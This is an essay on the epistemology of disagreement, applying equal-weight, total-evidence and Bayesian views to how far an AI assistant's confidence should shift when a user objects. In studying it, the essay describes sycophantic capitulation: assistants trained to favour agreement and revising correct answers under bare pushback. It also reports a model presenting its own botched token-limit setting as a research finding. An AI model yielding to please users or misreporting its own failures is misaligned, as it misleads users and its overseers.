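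If someone disputes your claim that 2 + 2 = 4, an ordinary slip on your part doesn't plausibly explain the disagreement. Whether a party may keep its view therefore depends on how likely each party is to have made the kind of mistake that would produce the disagreement. That likelihood can differ greatly between two claims held with the same confidence, so an assistant can't decide whether to stand firm by looking only at how confident it is.

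Besong raises a different problem in *Disagreeing with Confidence*. You always have more information about yourself than about your peer. If that is always enough to break the tie, anyone with high justified confidence may dismiss a peer who disagrees, which is dogmatism. Defenders of the equal weight view can accept such information when it favours one side, because you can have it without relying on the disputed reasoning.

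An assistant has some personal information, such as whether it ran a calculator, looked up a page or contradicted itself earlier in the conversation. But it has nothing as useful as a person's sense of being tired or drunk, and it may misremember a date without any sign of error. Even its internal probabilities are an uncertain guide because, as Kim and Kang found, they depend heavily on the preceding text.

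The assistant needs little personal information to keep its view that 2 + 2 = 4 when a user objects. Tests can show that it almost never gets such sums wrong, and users often type things as jokes or to see how it will react.

### Counting all the evidence

On Kelly's later position, the *total evidence view*, the right credence depends on both the first-order evidence and the two parties' opinions. Suppose you have a credence of 0.2 in some claim and I have 0.8, and our shared evidence supports 0.2. On the equal weight view, we should both move to 0.5. Kelly thinks you should move up a little and I should move down a lot, and finds it implausible that we should revise our credences equally. The equal weight view gives our shared evidence no further role once we know each other's opinions.

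He sees no justification for ignoring it. A forecaster's prediction is evidence of rain because it is a reliable sign of rain, just as litmus paper turning red is evidence of an acid. If opinions and other facts count as evidence for the same reason, we should weigh both.

The view has no formula for weighing first-order evidence against other people's opinions. Strong first-order evidence can outweigh a peer's opinion almost completely, as when your friend says each person's share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. A large number of independent opinions can outweigh the first-order evidence, as they did for the mathematician.

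Elga's argument about the horse races has less force against Kelly's view than against self-trust, because Kelly doesn't say that you may be 70% confident of being right whenever you and your friend disagree. Sometimes the evidence should lead you to suspect yourself. But if your friend's opinions repeatedly turn out to be poorly supported, and you recognise this because you have judged the evidence better, Kelly thinks you may reasonably stop regarding her as a peer. An assistant would have to be careful here, because a worse judge could reason the same way and feel equally entitled to the conclusion.

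Kelly's *Bootstrapping* case is meant to show what goes wrong when we consider only the peers' opinions. Two peers have a complicated body of evidence that supports a credence of 0.3 in some claim. Both misjudge it badly, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They then split the difference and settle on 0.8. The equal weight view seems to imply that 0.8 is now their rational credence. Kelly doubts that they can reach a rational credence just by averaging two misjudgments.

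The main reply is that someone can respond rationally to new evidence and still end up with an irrational belief. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the example of Jack, who hears a bump in the night and irrationally concludes that an intruder is either upstairs or downstairs. He has several pets and an old house, so he should know better. He searches upstairs and finds nobody. Given what he already believes, it is reasonable for him to infer that the intruder is downstairs, but this new belief is still irrational because it depends on his first conclusion.

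Christensen replies to Kelly that the equal weight view is about how to respond to one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion, and that we can't expect this to correct every earlier mistake. So the two peers in Bootstrapping may have responded correctly to each other and still not be justified in being 0.8 confident.

Kelly has a further objection. Suppose you start with a credence of 0.2 and I start with 0.8, and we both move to 0.5. We now have the same evidence and the same credence, so it is hard to see how yours could be rational and mine not.

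Christensen replies that our evidence isn't quite the same, because the same fact can mean different things to different people. He imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that impairs people's algebraic reasoning without their noticing. Learning that he had a 50% chance of receiving the drug should make him doubt his own algebra, but it gives an onlooker no reason to doubt hers. Similarly, I can check my reasoning against your opinion but not against my own. The original evidence and your opinion both gave me reason to move towards 0.2, while only my mistaken opinion drew you away from it. This is why 0.5 is a worse place for me to end up than for you.

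Other defenders of conciliation limit who must conciliate. *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a response that requires it only of people whose beliefs were rational before the disagreement. An assistant would struggle to follow this rule because it would first have to know whether it had judged its evidence well.

The distinction between response and result matters for testing assistants. Suppose an assistant retrieves documents that support a confidence of only 0.3 in the answer 1874, but misreads them and reports 0.8. When a peer objects, it drops to 0.5. Comparing its confidence before and after the objection could show that it moved by the right amount, but comparing its final confidence with what the documents support would show that it is still overconfident. Developers need both measurements, because training the assistant to respond differently to users won't necessarily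 teach it to read documents accurately.

The total evidence view is also difficult to follow as an instruction. The assistant has to rely on its own reading of its documents to judge what they support, and that reading may be where it went wrong. At best, it can use its confidence to estimate how strong the evidence is, which is useful only to the extent that its confidence tracks its accuracy.

This difficulty may not matter much for the bridge. Kelly accepts that two people who see different horses win a close race should suspend judgment, because each has gained the other's visual evidence and the combined evidence favours neither horse. An assistant and a user who remember different dates from separate sources are in a similar position. Because the user's memory is new evidence, the total evidence view and the right reasons view would both give the same answer as equal weight. They differ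 from it mainly when both parties are interpreting the same material.

The table below compares the views on three disputes with a user who has been as reliable as the assistant on questions of that kind. In the bridge dispute, the assistant and the user rely on separate memories. In the Truman dispute, both have studied the same documents, and the assistant is 0.8 confident that a desire to intimidate the Soviet Union played a role.

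| View | The bridge opened in 1874 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Truman's motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Fall to 0.5 | Stay, because the user is probably not serious | Fall to about 0.5 |
| Private evidence | May stay at 0.8 | No help, since neither has special evidence | May stay at 0.8 if it has an insight the user lacks |
| Self-trust | May stay above 0.5 | Stay | May stay above 0.5 |
| Right reasons | Fall to about 0.5 | Stay | Stay at 0.8 if the documents support 0.8 |
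| Justificationist | Fall to about 0.5 | Stay, and stop treating the user as a peer | Fall to about 0.5 |
| Total evidence | Fall to about 0.5 | Stay | Settle between 0.5 and 0.8 if the documents support 0.8 |

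## When is the user the assistant's peer, superior or inferior?

On most of these views, the assistant should yield more to a user who is more likely to be right. It therefore needs some idea of how reliable the user is about the bridge, but it usually has little to go on, because it has no record of how often the user has been right about railway history.

### What makes one party more likely to be right

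The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight factors that help determine how likely someone is to answer a question correctly. The table below compares an assistant and a typical user who disagree about a fact on each of these factors, with distraction and attention combined into one.

| Factor | Assistant | User |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | High on many tasks, with failures that are hard to predict | Varies a great deal, and the assistant rarely knows it |
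| Evidence used | Training text, plus any pages it has retrieved | Perhaps the plaque on the bridge, perhaps a vague memory |
| Background knowledge | Very broad, but thin on local, private and recent matters | Narrower, but sometimes deep on exactly those matters |
| Time spent | Usually seconds or minutes | Anything from a glance to a career |
| Distraction and attention | Doesn't tire, but can overlook details in a long conversation | May be skimming the answer on a train |
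| Bias | Training that favours agreement, and errors common in its training text | May want a particular answer to be true |
| Intellectual virtues, such as care | May or may not check a date before giving it | May or may not check before objecting |

Peers don't have to match on every factor, as long as their advantages roughly cancel out. A resident who has read one good history of the line might be as reliable about this bridge as an assistant that has read about thousands of others. Some philosophers use a stricter definition that requires peers to be equal on every factor. An assistant and a user would almost never meet it, because they get their evidence in such different ways.

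In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) warn that concepts such as intelligence and freedom from bias hardly apply to AI systems, and that using these concepts to decide who is a peer risks misclassifying the systems. Counting right answers avoids this problem, but it works only where someone can check the answers. Pozzi and colleagues point out that accuracy is a better measure of a diagnosis than of a recommended treatment.

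### Reliable overall, or reliable when you disagree?

Two parties can be about equally reliable overall even though one is much more likely to be right when they disagree. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, you are confident that global warming is happening. You think Taylor is about as likely as you to judge this correctly, because she knows the basic facts about the expert consensus as well as you do. But if you learned that she denied it, you would be 95% confident that you were right. The encyclopedia calls Taylor your *likelihood peer* but not your *conditional peer*. A conditional peer is as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree. Janice and Danny, the students who often get different answers to homework problems, are peers in both senses, because each has been right in 40% of their disagreements.

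The Taylor example would be inconsistent if you and Taylor were exactly equally reliable, since each of you would then be right equally often when you disagreed. But two people can differ slightly in overall reliability and still differ greatly in how often they are right when they disagree. Suppose you and Taylor judge 1,000 claims of this kind and disagree about 20, and you are right about 19 of those. Your total scores differ by just 18 in 1,000, so it would be natural to call you equally reliable, yet her disagreement should hardly change your confidence.

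Users and assistants would also get nearly identical scores on a quiz that asked for the capital of the UK, but an assistant should still be confident in London when a user denies it. Dates of bridges are different because people and assistants often get them wrong. When the two often disagree, a two-point difference in their overall scores can't make one side right in nearly as large a share of the disagreements.

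By Elga's test, two parties are peers if they are equally likely to be right when they disagree. Developers who want to know how much weight users' objections deserve therefore need to find out who was right when the assistant and its users disagreed. They will learn little from comparing the assistant's test scores with people's.

### How standing changes with the question

Users often ask about things they already partly know, such as their town's building code, a patient they have examined or a contract they helped to write. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots using addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to give an address's congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. A resident who knows their own district is the assistant's superior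 on that question, even if the assistant knows far more about how Congress works.

Assistants also differ in accuracy. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) cites an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots, which found that 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics in October 2026 were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used Anthropic's developer interface, though the nonprofit behind the study found comparable answers on the web.

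The same voter's objection should therefore count for more against some assistants than others. But these figures don't show that voters are superior to chatbots on voting rules in general, because they don't measure how often voters get their own registration deadlines wrong.

An assistant's general test scores are a poor guide to how it compares with the user on a particular task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

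Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that, in an earlier round, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks requiring judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who read this and said only "No, that's wrong" would have been right, even if Astra was much better than that researcher at mathematics.

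Sometimes neither party is clearly better placed because each knows about a different part of the problem. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, which produced the best outcomes in similar patients. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, has heard the patient's worries about bleeding, can see that the patient is stable, and prefers to monitor them without treatment. Pozzi and colleagues say we should consider that both might be wrong, or both partly right. The user and the assistant could also both be partly right about when the bridge opened, if it opened to goods trains in 1874 and to passengers in 1876.

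### When the assistant doesn't know who the user is

Suppose you and a neighbour disagree about whether your property taxes will rise next year, and you have no idea how much she knows about local politics. The encyclopedia calls such disagreements "unknown cases" and suggests responding as you would to a peer. It compares them to judging who is heavier. Two people rarely weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell who is heavier, you should act as if they do.

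The encyclopedia's suggestion is reasonable, but it applies only when there is no good reason to think either party is better placed. An assistant could have such a reason even if it knows nothing about a particular user. Someone who weighs 120 kilograms should expect a stranger to weigh less, and an assistant could similarly know how often people who object to its answers on a subject turn out to be right. If they are right in 30 of every 100 disputes about the dates of bridges, the assistant should treat an unknown objector as its inferior in such disputes. If they are right in 70, it should treat the objector as its superior.

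The average should cover people who object, not all users. Most people who ask when a bridge opened have no opinion about the date, so those who dispute the answer probably know more than most. When a mistake is popular, those who object can know less than most. An assistant that correctly says the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons may hear objections mainly from people who think the cause is the Earth's distance from the sun.

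To measure this average, developers would have to look up the facts for a sample of disputed answers and decide which disputes to group together. Disputes about railway bridges in small towns resemble this case more closely than disputes about dates in general, but there will be fewer of them to check.

A measured average would also affect the choice between Christensen's two rules for conciliating. The more permissive rule lets an assistant keep its confidence when a complete stranger disagrees. But if the assistant knows that objectors are usually right about such questions, it has an independent reason to lower its confidence, even if it knows nothing else about this particular objector.

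The assistant may also have evidence about the individual user's expertise. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence a novice could use to identify an expert: the expert's arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track record. A bare objection contains no arguments and doesn't show that anyone else agrees. The assistant usually can't verify a user's claim to be a railway historian, but the claim deserves some weight if people who make it are right more often than people who don't. Interests can count against an objector, as when a tenant disputes an answer that the landlord may keep the deposit.

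Track record is probably the most useful of these. If a user has already disputed two dates in the conversation and archive pages showed the user was right both times, their third objection deserves more weight than a stranger's.

Alnasser and colleagues found that when users challenged health advice, models deferred to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies, compared with 49% for legal advice and 6% for factual questions. This makes sense when neither the assistant nor the user is qualified, but it's little use when the user is a doctor who objects to a dosage.

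### Can an AI system be a peer or an authority?

Some philosophers think that accuracy can't make an AI system an expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding, as well as intellectual abilities that AI systems don't show. But they allow that a person who uses an AI system well can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this hybrid can be an expert and an authority. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly denies that language models form beliefs or weigh evidence, even when their outputs look just like human judgements.

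Others think reliability is enough. The philosopher Rico Hauswald, as summarised in Marinov's *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026), accepts that an AI system can't testify in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't believe what it tells us. But he thinks it can play a similar role if we have reliable indications that it produces correct answers in the relevant field.

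Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI and human experts against Boisseau's criticism. They say the comparison is meant only to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. According to Marinov, they also discuss peer disagreement with a machine, whose track record can justify treating it as comparably competent.

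Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that we should reject definitions of authority that require beliefs, because it is so plausible that AI systems already serve as authorities. This argument is unlikely to persuade Ferrario and colleagues, who deny that AI systems are authorities.

We can decide how confident an assistant should be without settling whether it understands its answers. Two equally reliable thermometers deserve equal weight, even though neither understands temperature. But understanding may matter indirectly, because someone who understands why an answer is usually right may notice when an unusual case makes it wrong. A track record covers only the kinds of question that somebody has tested, so an assistant with an excellent record on famous bridges may be much less reliable on obscure ones.

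### When the AI must decide whether to defer

Most of this literature is about when people should defer to AI, and only some of its arguments apply when an AI must decide whether to defer to a person. Doubts about whether AI systems understand anything give an assistant no extra reason to yield. If it has a record of being right 80% of the time on such questions, a lack of understanding doesn't lower that figure.

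Lange discusses *preemptionism*, the view that you should replace your own reasons with the verdict of an authority that reliably outperforms you. Its defenders argue that you will be right less often if you mix the verdict with your own reasons. An assistant that followed this view would discard all its evidence for 1874 whenever a superior objected. Lange rejects preemptionism for people who use AI, partly because many AI systems give no reasons that people could put in place of their own. A bare objection doesn't supply such reasons either. Lange also worries that people who always defer will lose their expertise, but this worry doesn't apply to an assistant, since deferring in one conversation doesn't erase a model's knowledge of bridges.

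Lange's alternative is to treat the authority's verdict as one reason among others, and to defer unless one of four conditions holds. Reversed, these would let an assistant withhold deference from a superior user in the following cases:

- The question is outside the user's field, as when a railway historian disputes a point of tax law.
- The user has shown a bias or keeps making the same kind of mistake.
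- A comparably reliable source disagrees with the user.
- The assistant has evidence that the user has plausibly not considered.

The last condition is too easy for an assistant to meet, because the assistant has nearly always read something the user hasn't. The condition would be more useful if it required specific evidence, such as an archive page the assistant has just opened.

Pozzi and colleagues examine three approaches to disagreements between clinicians and AI systems, and these also change when the AI is the one deciding. Some writers favour deferring to the system because its training probably drew on the opinions of several expert clinicians. For an assistant, this is a reason to keep its view when a single user objects, since its answer may draw on many sources. The argument is stronger if those sources reached their views independently. Another approach is to ask a second clinician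 whenever the first disagrees with the system. This adds new evidence without requiring anyone to rank the two parties.

Others think clinicians should be able to overrule the system, for instance when they can't verify its output. One argument for this is that clinicians have to answer to patients for the treatment they choose. That is a reason to let the clinician decide, but it isn't evidence that the clinician is right. An assistant could accept Dr Parker's decision to monitor the patient and still think that blood thinners were more likely to help.

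## How much should one bare objection change the assistant's confidence?

How much an objection should change the assistant's confidence depends on how often users object to right answers and how often they object to wrong ones. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers like the one about the bridge, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.8, so that 800 are right and 200 are wrong. If users object to 5% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, they make 40 mistaken objections and 80 valid ones. A third of the disputed answers are right, so an objection should lower the assistant's confidence from 0.8 to 0.33.

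If users instead object to 20% of the right answers, they make 160 mistaken objections and the same 80 valid ones, so the assistant's confidence should fall only to 0.67. If they object to right and wrong answers equally often, its confidence should stay at 0.8.

### The rule in odds

These figures follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is simplest when written in odds, which are the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A credence of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

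An answer is right and draws an objection with probability P(right) × P(objection | right). It is wrong and draws one with probability P(wrong) × P(objection | wrong). Once a user has objected, only these two possibilities remain, so the new odds are the first product divided by the second:

odds after the objection = odds before it ÷ likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an objection if the answer is wrong divided by its probability if the answer is right. If users object to 5% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the ratio is 8, and an objection lowers the odds that the answer is right from 4 to 0.5, a probability of one third. If they object to 20% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the ratio is 2, and the odds fall from 4 to 2, a probability of two thirds.

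The strength of an objection as evidence depends only on the ratio of how often users object to wrong answers to how often they object to right ones. An objection from users who object to 1% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones is therefore as strong as one from users who object to 10% and 80%. An objection makes an answer more likely wrong than right only if this ratio exceeds the assistant's initial odds that the answer is right. For an answer held at 0.8 confidence, those odds are 4 to 1. Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96% of their 14 models' first answers to factual questions were correct, which gives odds of 24 to 1. An objection with a ratio of 8 would lower confidence in such an answer only to 0.75.

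Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, writes the same rule with logarithms, which turns it into a sum of the agent's assessment before the reply and the information in the reply. If the assistant also doubts its earlier checks because the user complained, it counts the complaint twice.

### What real objections are worth

Ma and colleagues class a bare objection as only pressure. If that is right, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the assistant should not change its confidence. Their classification is fair in an experiment that challenges every answer, but Bui points out that even a brief complaint can signal a real mistake.

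Shapira and colleagues note that Bayes' rule would give the right change in a model's confidence if we knew its initial confidence and how informative the source was, but that in conversation we usually know neither. Atwell and colleagues ask the model how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false. This shows whether the model's probabilities are consistent, but consistent probabilities could still be wrong about how its users behave.

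Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, provides some evidence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Huang selected replies in which the assistant challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, and used language models to classify whether the assistant was correct and whether the user's next message pushed back. After a challenge, users pushed back 19.3% of the time when the assistant was correct and 23.8% when it was incorrect. After an endorsement, the figures were 7.2% and 12.2%. The likelihood ratios are about 1.2 for challenges and 1.7 for endorsements, so an objection would lower the assistant's credence that it was correct from 0.8 to 0.76 after a challenge and to 0.70 after an endorsement.

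The true ratio for the bridge could well be higher. Huang's users had already taken a position, so some were probably just defending it, whereas our user only asked for a date. Errors in judging who was correct also tend to pull the two rates together. When a different model judged a sample of the challenges, the rates were 13.8% and 26.6%, a ratio of 1.9. But Huang also counted pushback that came with reasons, and a bare objection may be weaker evidence than one with reasons.

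An experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests a higher figure. When people received no feedback on their answers, an assistant persuaded them 81% of the time if it argued for a true answer and 48% if it argued for a false one. They were therefore 2.7 times as likely to remain unpersuaded when the answer was false (52% against 19%). If remaining unpersuaded counted as an objection, one objection would lower the assistant's confidence from 0.8 to 0.59, but people can remain unpersuaded without objecting.

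Simulated users can give a badly wrong estimate of the ratio, even though developers can produce as many of them as they need. Huang found that a GPT-based simulator pushed back on 16.2% of endorsements judged correct and 58.1% of those judged incorrect, a ratio of 3.6, compared with 1.7 for real users. After one objection, an assistant that learned from this simulator would lower its confidence from 0.8 to 0.53, when a real user's objection justified lowering it only to 0.70.

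### Two parties and a yes-or-no question

Developers who don't know the objection rates can still calculate the new credence from the reliability of the assistant and the user, at least when a question has only two answers. Suppose the assistant says the bridge opened before 1880 and the user says it didn't, so exactly one of them is right. Let *p* be the assistant's reliability, the probability that it is right on such questions, and let *r* be the user's.

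If their errors are independent, the assistant is right and the user wrong with probability *p*(1 − *r*), and the reverse happens with probability (1 − *p*)*r*. The probability that the assistant is right, given that they disagree, is therefore

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*].

With *p* = 0.8, an objection from an inferior who is right 60% of the time lowers the assistant's confidence to 0.73. An objection from a peer at 0.8 lowers it to 0.5, as the equal weight view requires, and one from a superior at 0.9 lowers it to 0.31. Even an inferior's objection should therefore lower the assistant's confidence somewhat, provided the inferior does better than chance. An objection from a user who is right half the time should leave it at 0.8.

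If the user is right only 40% of the time, the objection should raise the assistant's confidence to 0.86. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call such people anti-experts and suggest that most of us know of political pundits and film critics who qualify.

This is the odds rule again, with a likelihood ratio of *r*/(1 − *r*). It assumes that the user is sincere and is equally reliable whichever answer is true. Independence would fail if, for example, both parties learned the date from the same web page.

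The formula also assumes that users always voice their disagreements. A user with a reliability of 0.8 would then object to 20% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, far more often than Huang's users pushed back. But if users keep quiet about half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, the rates become 10% and 40% and the ratio is still 4. Keeping quiet changes the ratio only if how often users do it depends on who is right. Users who speak up only when they are sure probably deserve more weight than their overall reliability suggests.

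### When there are many possible answers

The bridge could have opened in any of many years, so the assistant and the user may both be wrong. Suppose the assistant gives 1874 a probability of 0.8 and each of 20 other years, including 1912, a probability of 0.01. The user knows the right year 80% of the time, and otherwise is equally likely to have any of the wrong years in mind.

The user objects 20% of the time if 1874 is right and 99% of the time if it is wrong, because even a mistaken user will probably have a wrong year other than 1874 in mind. This raises the likelihood ratio from 4 to 4.95, so the assistant's confidence should fall to 0.45 instead of 0.5.

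If the user said "It was 1912", the probability of 1874 would also fall to 0.45, but that of 1912 would rise from 0.01 to 0.45. After "That's wrong", the other 20 years share the remaining 0.55 equally, so each gets less than 0.03 and 1874 is still by far the most likely year.

A named year can also be much stronger or weaker evidence against 1874 than a bare objection, depending on the year:

- If the assistant had already given 1912 a probability of 0.15, hearing it from the user would lower 1874 to 0.06.
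- If the assistant had almost ruled 1912 out, with a probability of 0.0001, 1874 would fall only to 0.79, because the user is almost certainly mistaken.
- If half of all mistaken users say 1912, perhaps because a plaque gives the date of a repair, 1874 would fall only to 0.75.

In all three cases, "That's wrong" would lower the assistant's confidence in 1874 to about 0.45, because the assistant has to allow for every year the user might have in mind.

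### Averaging or multiplying credences

Sometimes a user gives a degree of confidence instead of a flat "No". Suppose the assistant is 0.9 confident that the bridge opened before 1880, and the user gives this a 40% chance. Averaging the two credences gives 0.65. Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds instead. The assistant's odds are 9 and the user's are 2/3, so the new odds are 6 and the new credence is 0.86. For credences *p* and *q*, the formula is

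*pq* / [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

Easwaran and colleagues trace the rule to George Boole's 1857 article on the testimony of witnesses. The two-party formula is the special case in which an objection from a user of reliability *r* counts as a credence of 1 − *r* in the assistant's answer.

Multiplying the assistant's odds by the user's treats the user's opinion as separate evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes a similar result for opinions about objective chances, where multiplying in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. If you and a friend start with no view about a coin's bias, and you see ten tosses while your friend sees ten others, multiplying your opinions gives the same result as seeing all twenty. The formula also assumes that a credence of 0.5 is no evidence either way, and that the user's odds match the strength of the evidence their opinion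 provides. For example, the user must be two thirds as likely to report 0.4 if the claim is true as if it is false.

Averaging two credences makes most sense when the second opinion adds no new information, because the result can never be higher or lower than both, so agreement can't count as further evidence. Multiplying the odds does let agreement count. In Christensen's example, two doctors are 0.97 and 0.96 confident in the same dosage, and multiplying their odds gives a combined confidence above 0.998.

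The result of averaging also depends on the order in which people speak. Someone with a credence of 0.3 who meets a peer at 0.5 and then one at 0.8 ends at 0.6, but ends at 0.525 if they meet them in the opposite order. Multiplying the odds gives 0.63 in either order.

But if the parties share evidence, multiplying can change their credences too much. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two meteorologists study the same data. Each is sure that the data support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, and is 75% confident that it is 60%, so each has a credence of 0.55 in rain. Multiplying those credences gives 0.60. But they made independent judgments only about what the data support. Multiplying their confidence in the 60% reading instead raises it to 0.9, which makes the credence in rain 0.58.

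The formula for two answers can also mislead when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you it is either 8 or 9 April, with a credence of 0.5 in each. If you ask only whether it is 8 April, the formula treats her 0.5 as no evidence and leaves you at 1 in 365. Easwaran and colleagues avoid this by multiplying your credence by Alice's for each possible date, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

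The same correction matters for the bridge. Suppose a user gives 1874 a 40% chance and each of the 20 other years 3%. The two-answer formula would lower the assistant's confidence in 1874 from 80% to 73%, but the full version would raise it to 98%, because the user also thinks 1874 is by far the most likely year.

The full version assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting. Easwaran and colleagues think this may be a useful approximation for shares of a restaurant bill between $40 and $45, but not when someone is almost sure that the share is $385.

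The table shows how confident an assistant that starts at 0.8 should be after a bare objection. The dates column uses the 21 possible years above, and the averaging column treats the objection as a credence of 1 − *r*.

| User's reliability | Yes-or-no question | Date of the bridge | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (inferior) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 (peer) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 (superior) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

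If two peers have credences of 0.8 and 0.2 on a yes-or-no question, averaging and multiplying both give 0.5, because the two credences are equally far from 0.5. Easwaran and colleagues think philosophers have relied so much on symmetrical examples like this that they came to identify equal weight with averaging. Multiplying also gives the two parties equal weight, since swapping their credences doesn't change the result.

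When the user has separate knowledge of the bridge, multiplying is better than averaging for a bare objection. Averaging would make the assistant yield too much to a user who is less reliable than it is and too little to one who is more reliable.

### Why silence says little

If objections are evidence that an answer is wrong, silence must be evidence that it is right, though usually much weaker evidence. When users object to 5% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, they leave 760 of the 800 right answers and 120 of the 200 wrong ones unchallenged. The assistant's confidence in an unchallenged answer should therefore rise from 0.8 to 0.86, whereas an objection should lower it to 0.33. On Huang's figures, it should rise only to 0.81, because at least three quarters of the users who replied to a wrong answer did not push back.

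*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found at least one error in nine of the 12 responses it checked that contained factual claims. Users did not always notice the errors, and two chose the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

Users who notice an error may not mention it. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) described correcting a chatbot without success, and some preferred to start a new chat. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations and found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude had produced something like a document or code. Anthropic suggests that users may question work less when it looks finished, or may test it outside the conversation, where the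 assistant would not learn the result.

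## What if the user is repeating someone else's view?

The formula for two parties assumes that the assistant and the user make their mistakes independently, but often they don't. The user may be repeating what another chatbot told them, reading from a page in the assistant's training text, or quoting the assistant's own earlier reply. Similarly, a second objection from the same user may add nothing to the first.

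### Copying in an exam

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines cheating in a logic exam. You can see the answers of three classmates who are equally good at logic. Anna answered "no", while Beth and Chad answered "yes". That seems a good reason to write "yes", until you learn that Chad copied Beth. His answer was bound to match hers whether or not she was right, so it gives you no further reason to believe her.

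Elga and Kelly disagree about how to respond to a peer, but Barnett quotes both to support this verdict. Elga calls it "completely uncontroversial" that a further opinion should change your view only to the extent that it is independent of the opinions you have already counted. Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

Lackey rejects this principle, because people who follow others may still filter what they accept. Chad may have checked Beth's answer before copying it, or at least made sure she was good at logic. Either way, his agreement gives you some extra reason to trust her answer. If he copied blindly, Lackey says he wasn't her peer, since he would have copied nonsense just as readily. On this account, we don't need a special principle about dependence to explain why his answer counts for nothing.

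Barnett accepts the point about checking but gives a case in which everyone is competent and nobody copies. Millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, while Dawn goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the two answers are equally likely to be right. Everyone who used the strut was bound to give the same answer, so their agreement counts as only one opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a less extreme version, in which people share religious or political beliefs because they grew up in the same region or went to the same schools.

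According to Barnett, the significance of a second opinion depends on how far you could have predicted it from the first. This also explains Lackey's cases. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad corrects half of her mistakes and otherwise copies her. When they agree, they are right ten times in eleven, or 91%, compared with 83% for Beth alone and 96% when two independent students, each as good as Beth, agree.

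A second opinion can be unpredictable and still add no evidence. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He is right more often than not, but if you have already seen Beth's answer, you learn from his only whether he rolled a six. A second opinion adds evidence only if it could have differed from the first for a reason connected with the truth.

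### Two objections to the same date

Suppose two people share a conversation with the assistant, and both say that its answer, 1874, is wrong. If they judged independently, each would object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. One objection therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 and lowers the assistant's confidence from 0.8 to 0.57. The effect of the second objection depends on the same ratio for the second person, calculated only from cases where the first person objected.

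If the second person judges independently, that ratio is also 3, so the combined ratio is 9 and confidence falls to 0.31. If the second person always copies the first, they object whenever the first does, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the second ratio is 1 and the combined ratio stays at 3.

If a second person copies the first half the time, at random, the second objection loses much more than half its value. The second person objects with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the answer is wrong, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is right. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.33, which brings the combined ratio to 4 and lowers confidence to 0.5.

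The table adds what happens if the second person says instead that 1874 is right, assuming that anyone who doesn't object says so.

| Second person | Confidence if they also object | Confidence if they say 1874 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Copies half the time | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Always copies | 0.57 | Cannot happen |

When someone who often copies disagrees with the first person, they can't have been copying this time, so their opinion counts in full.

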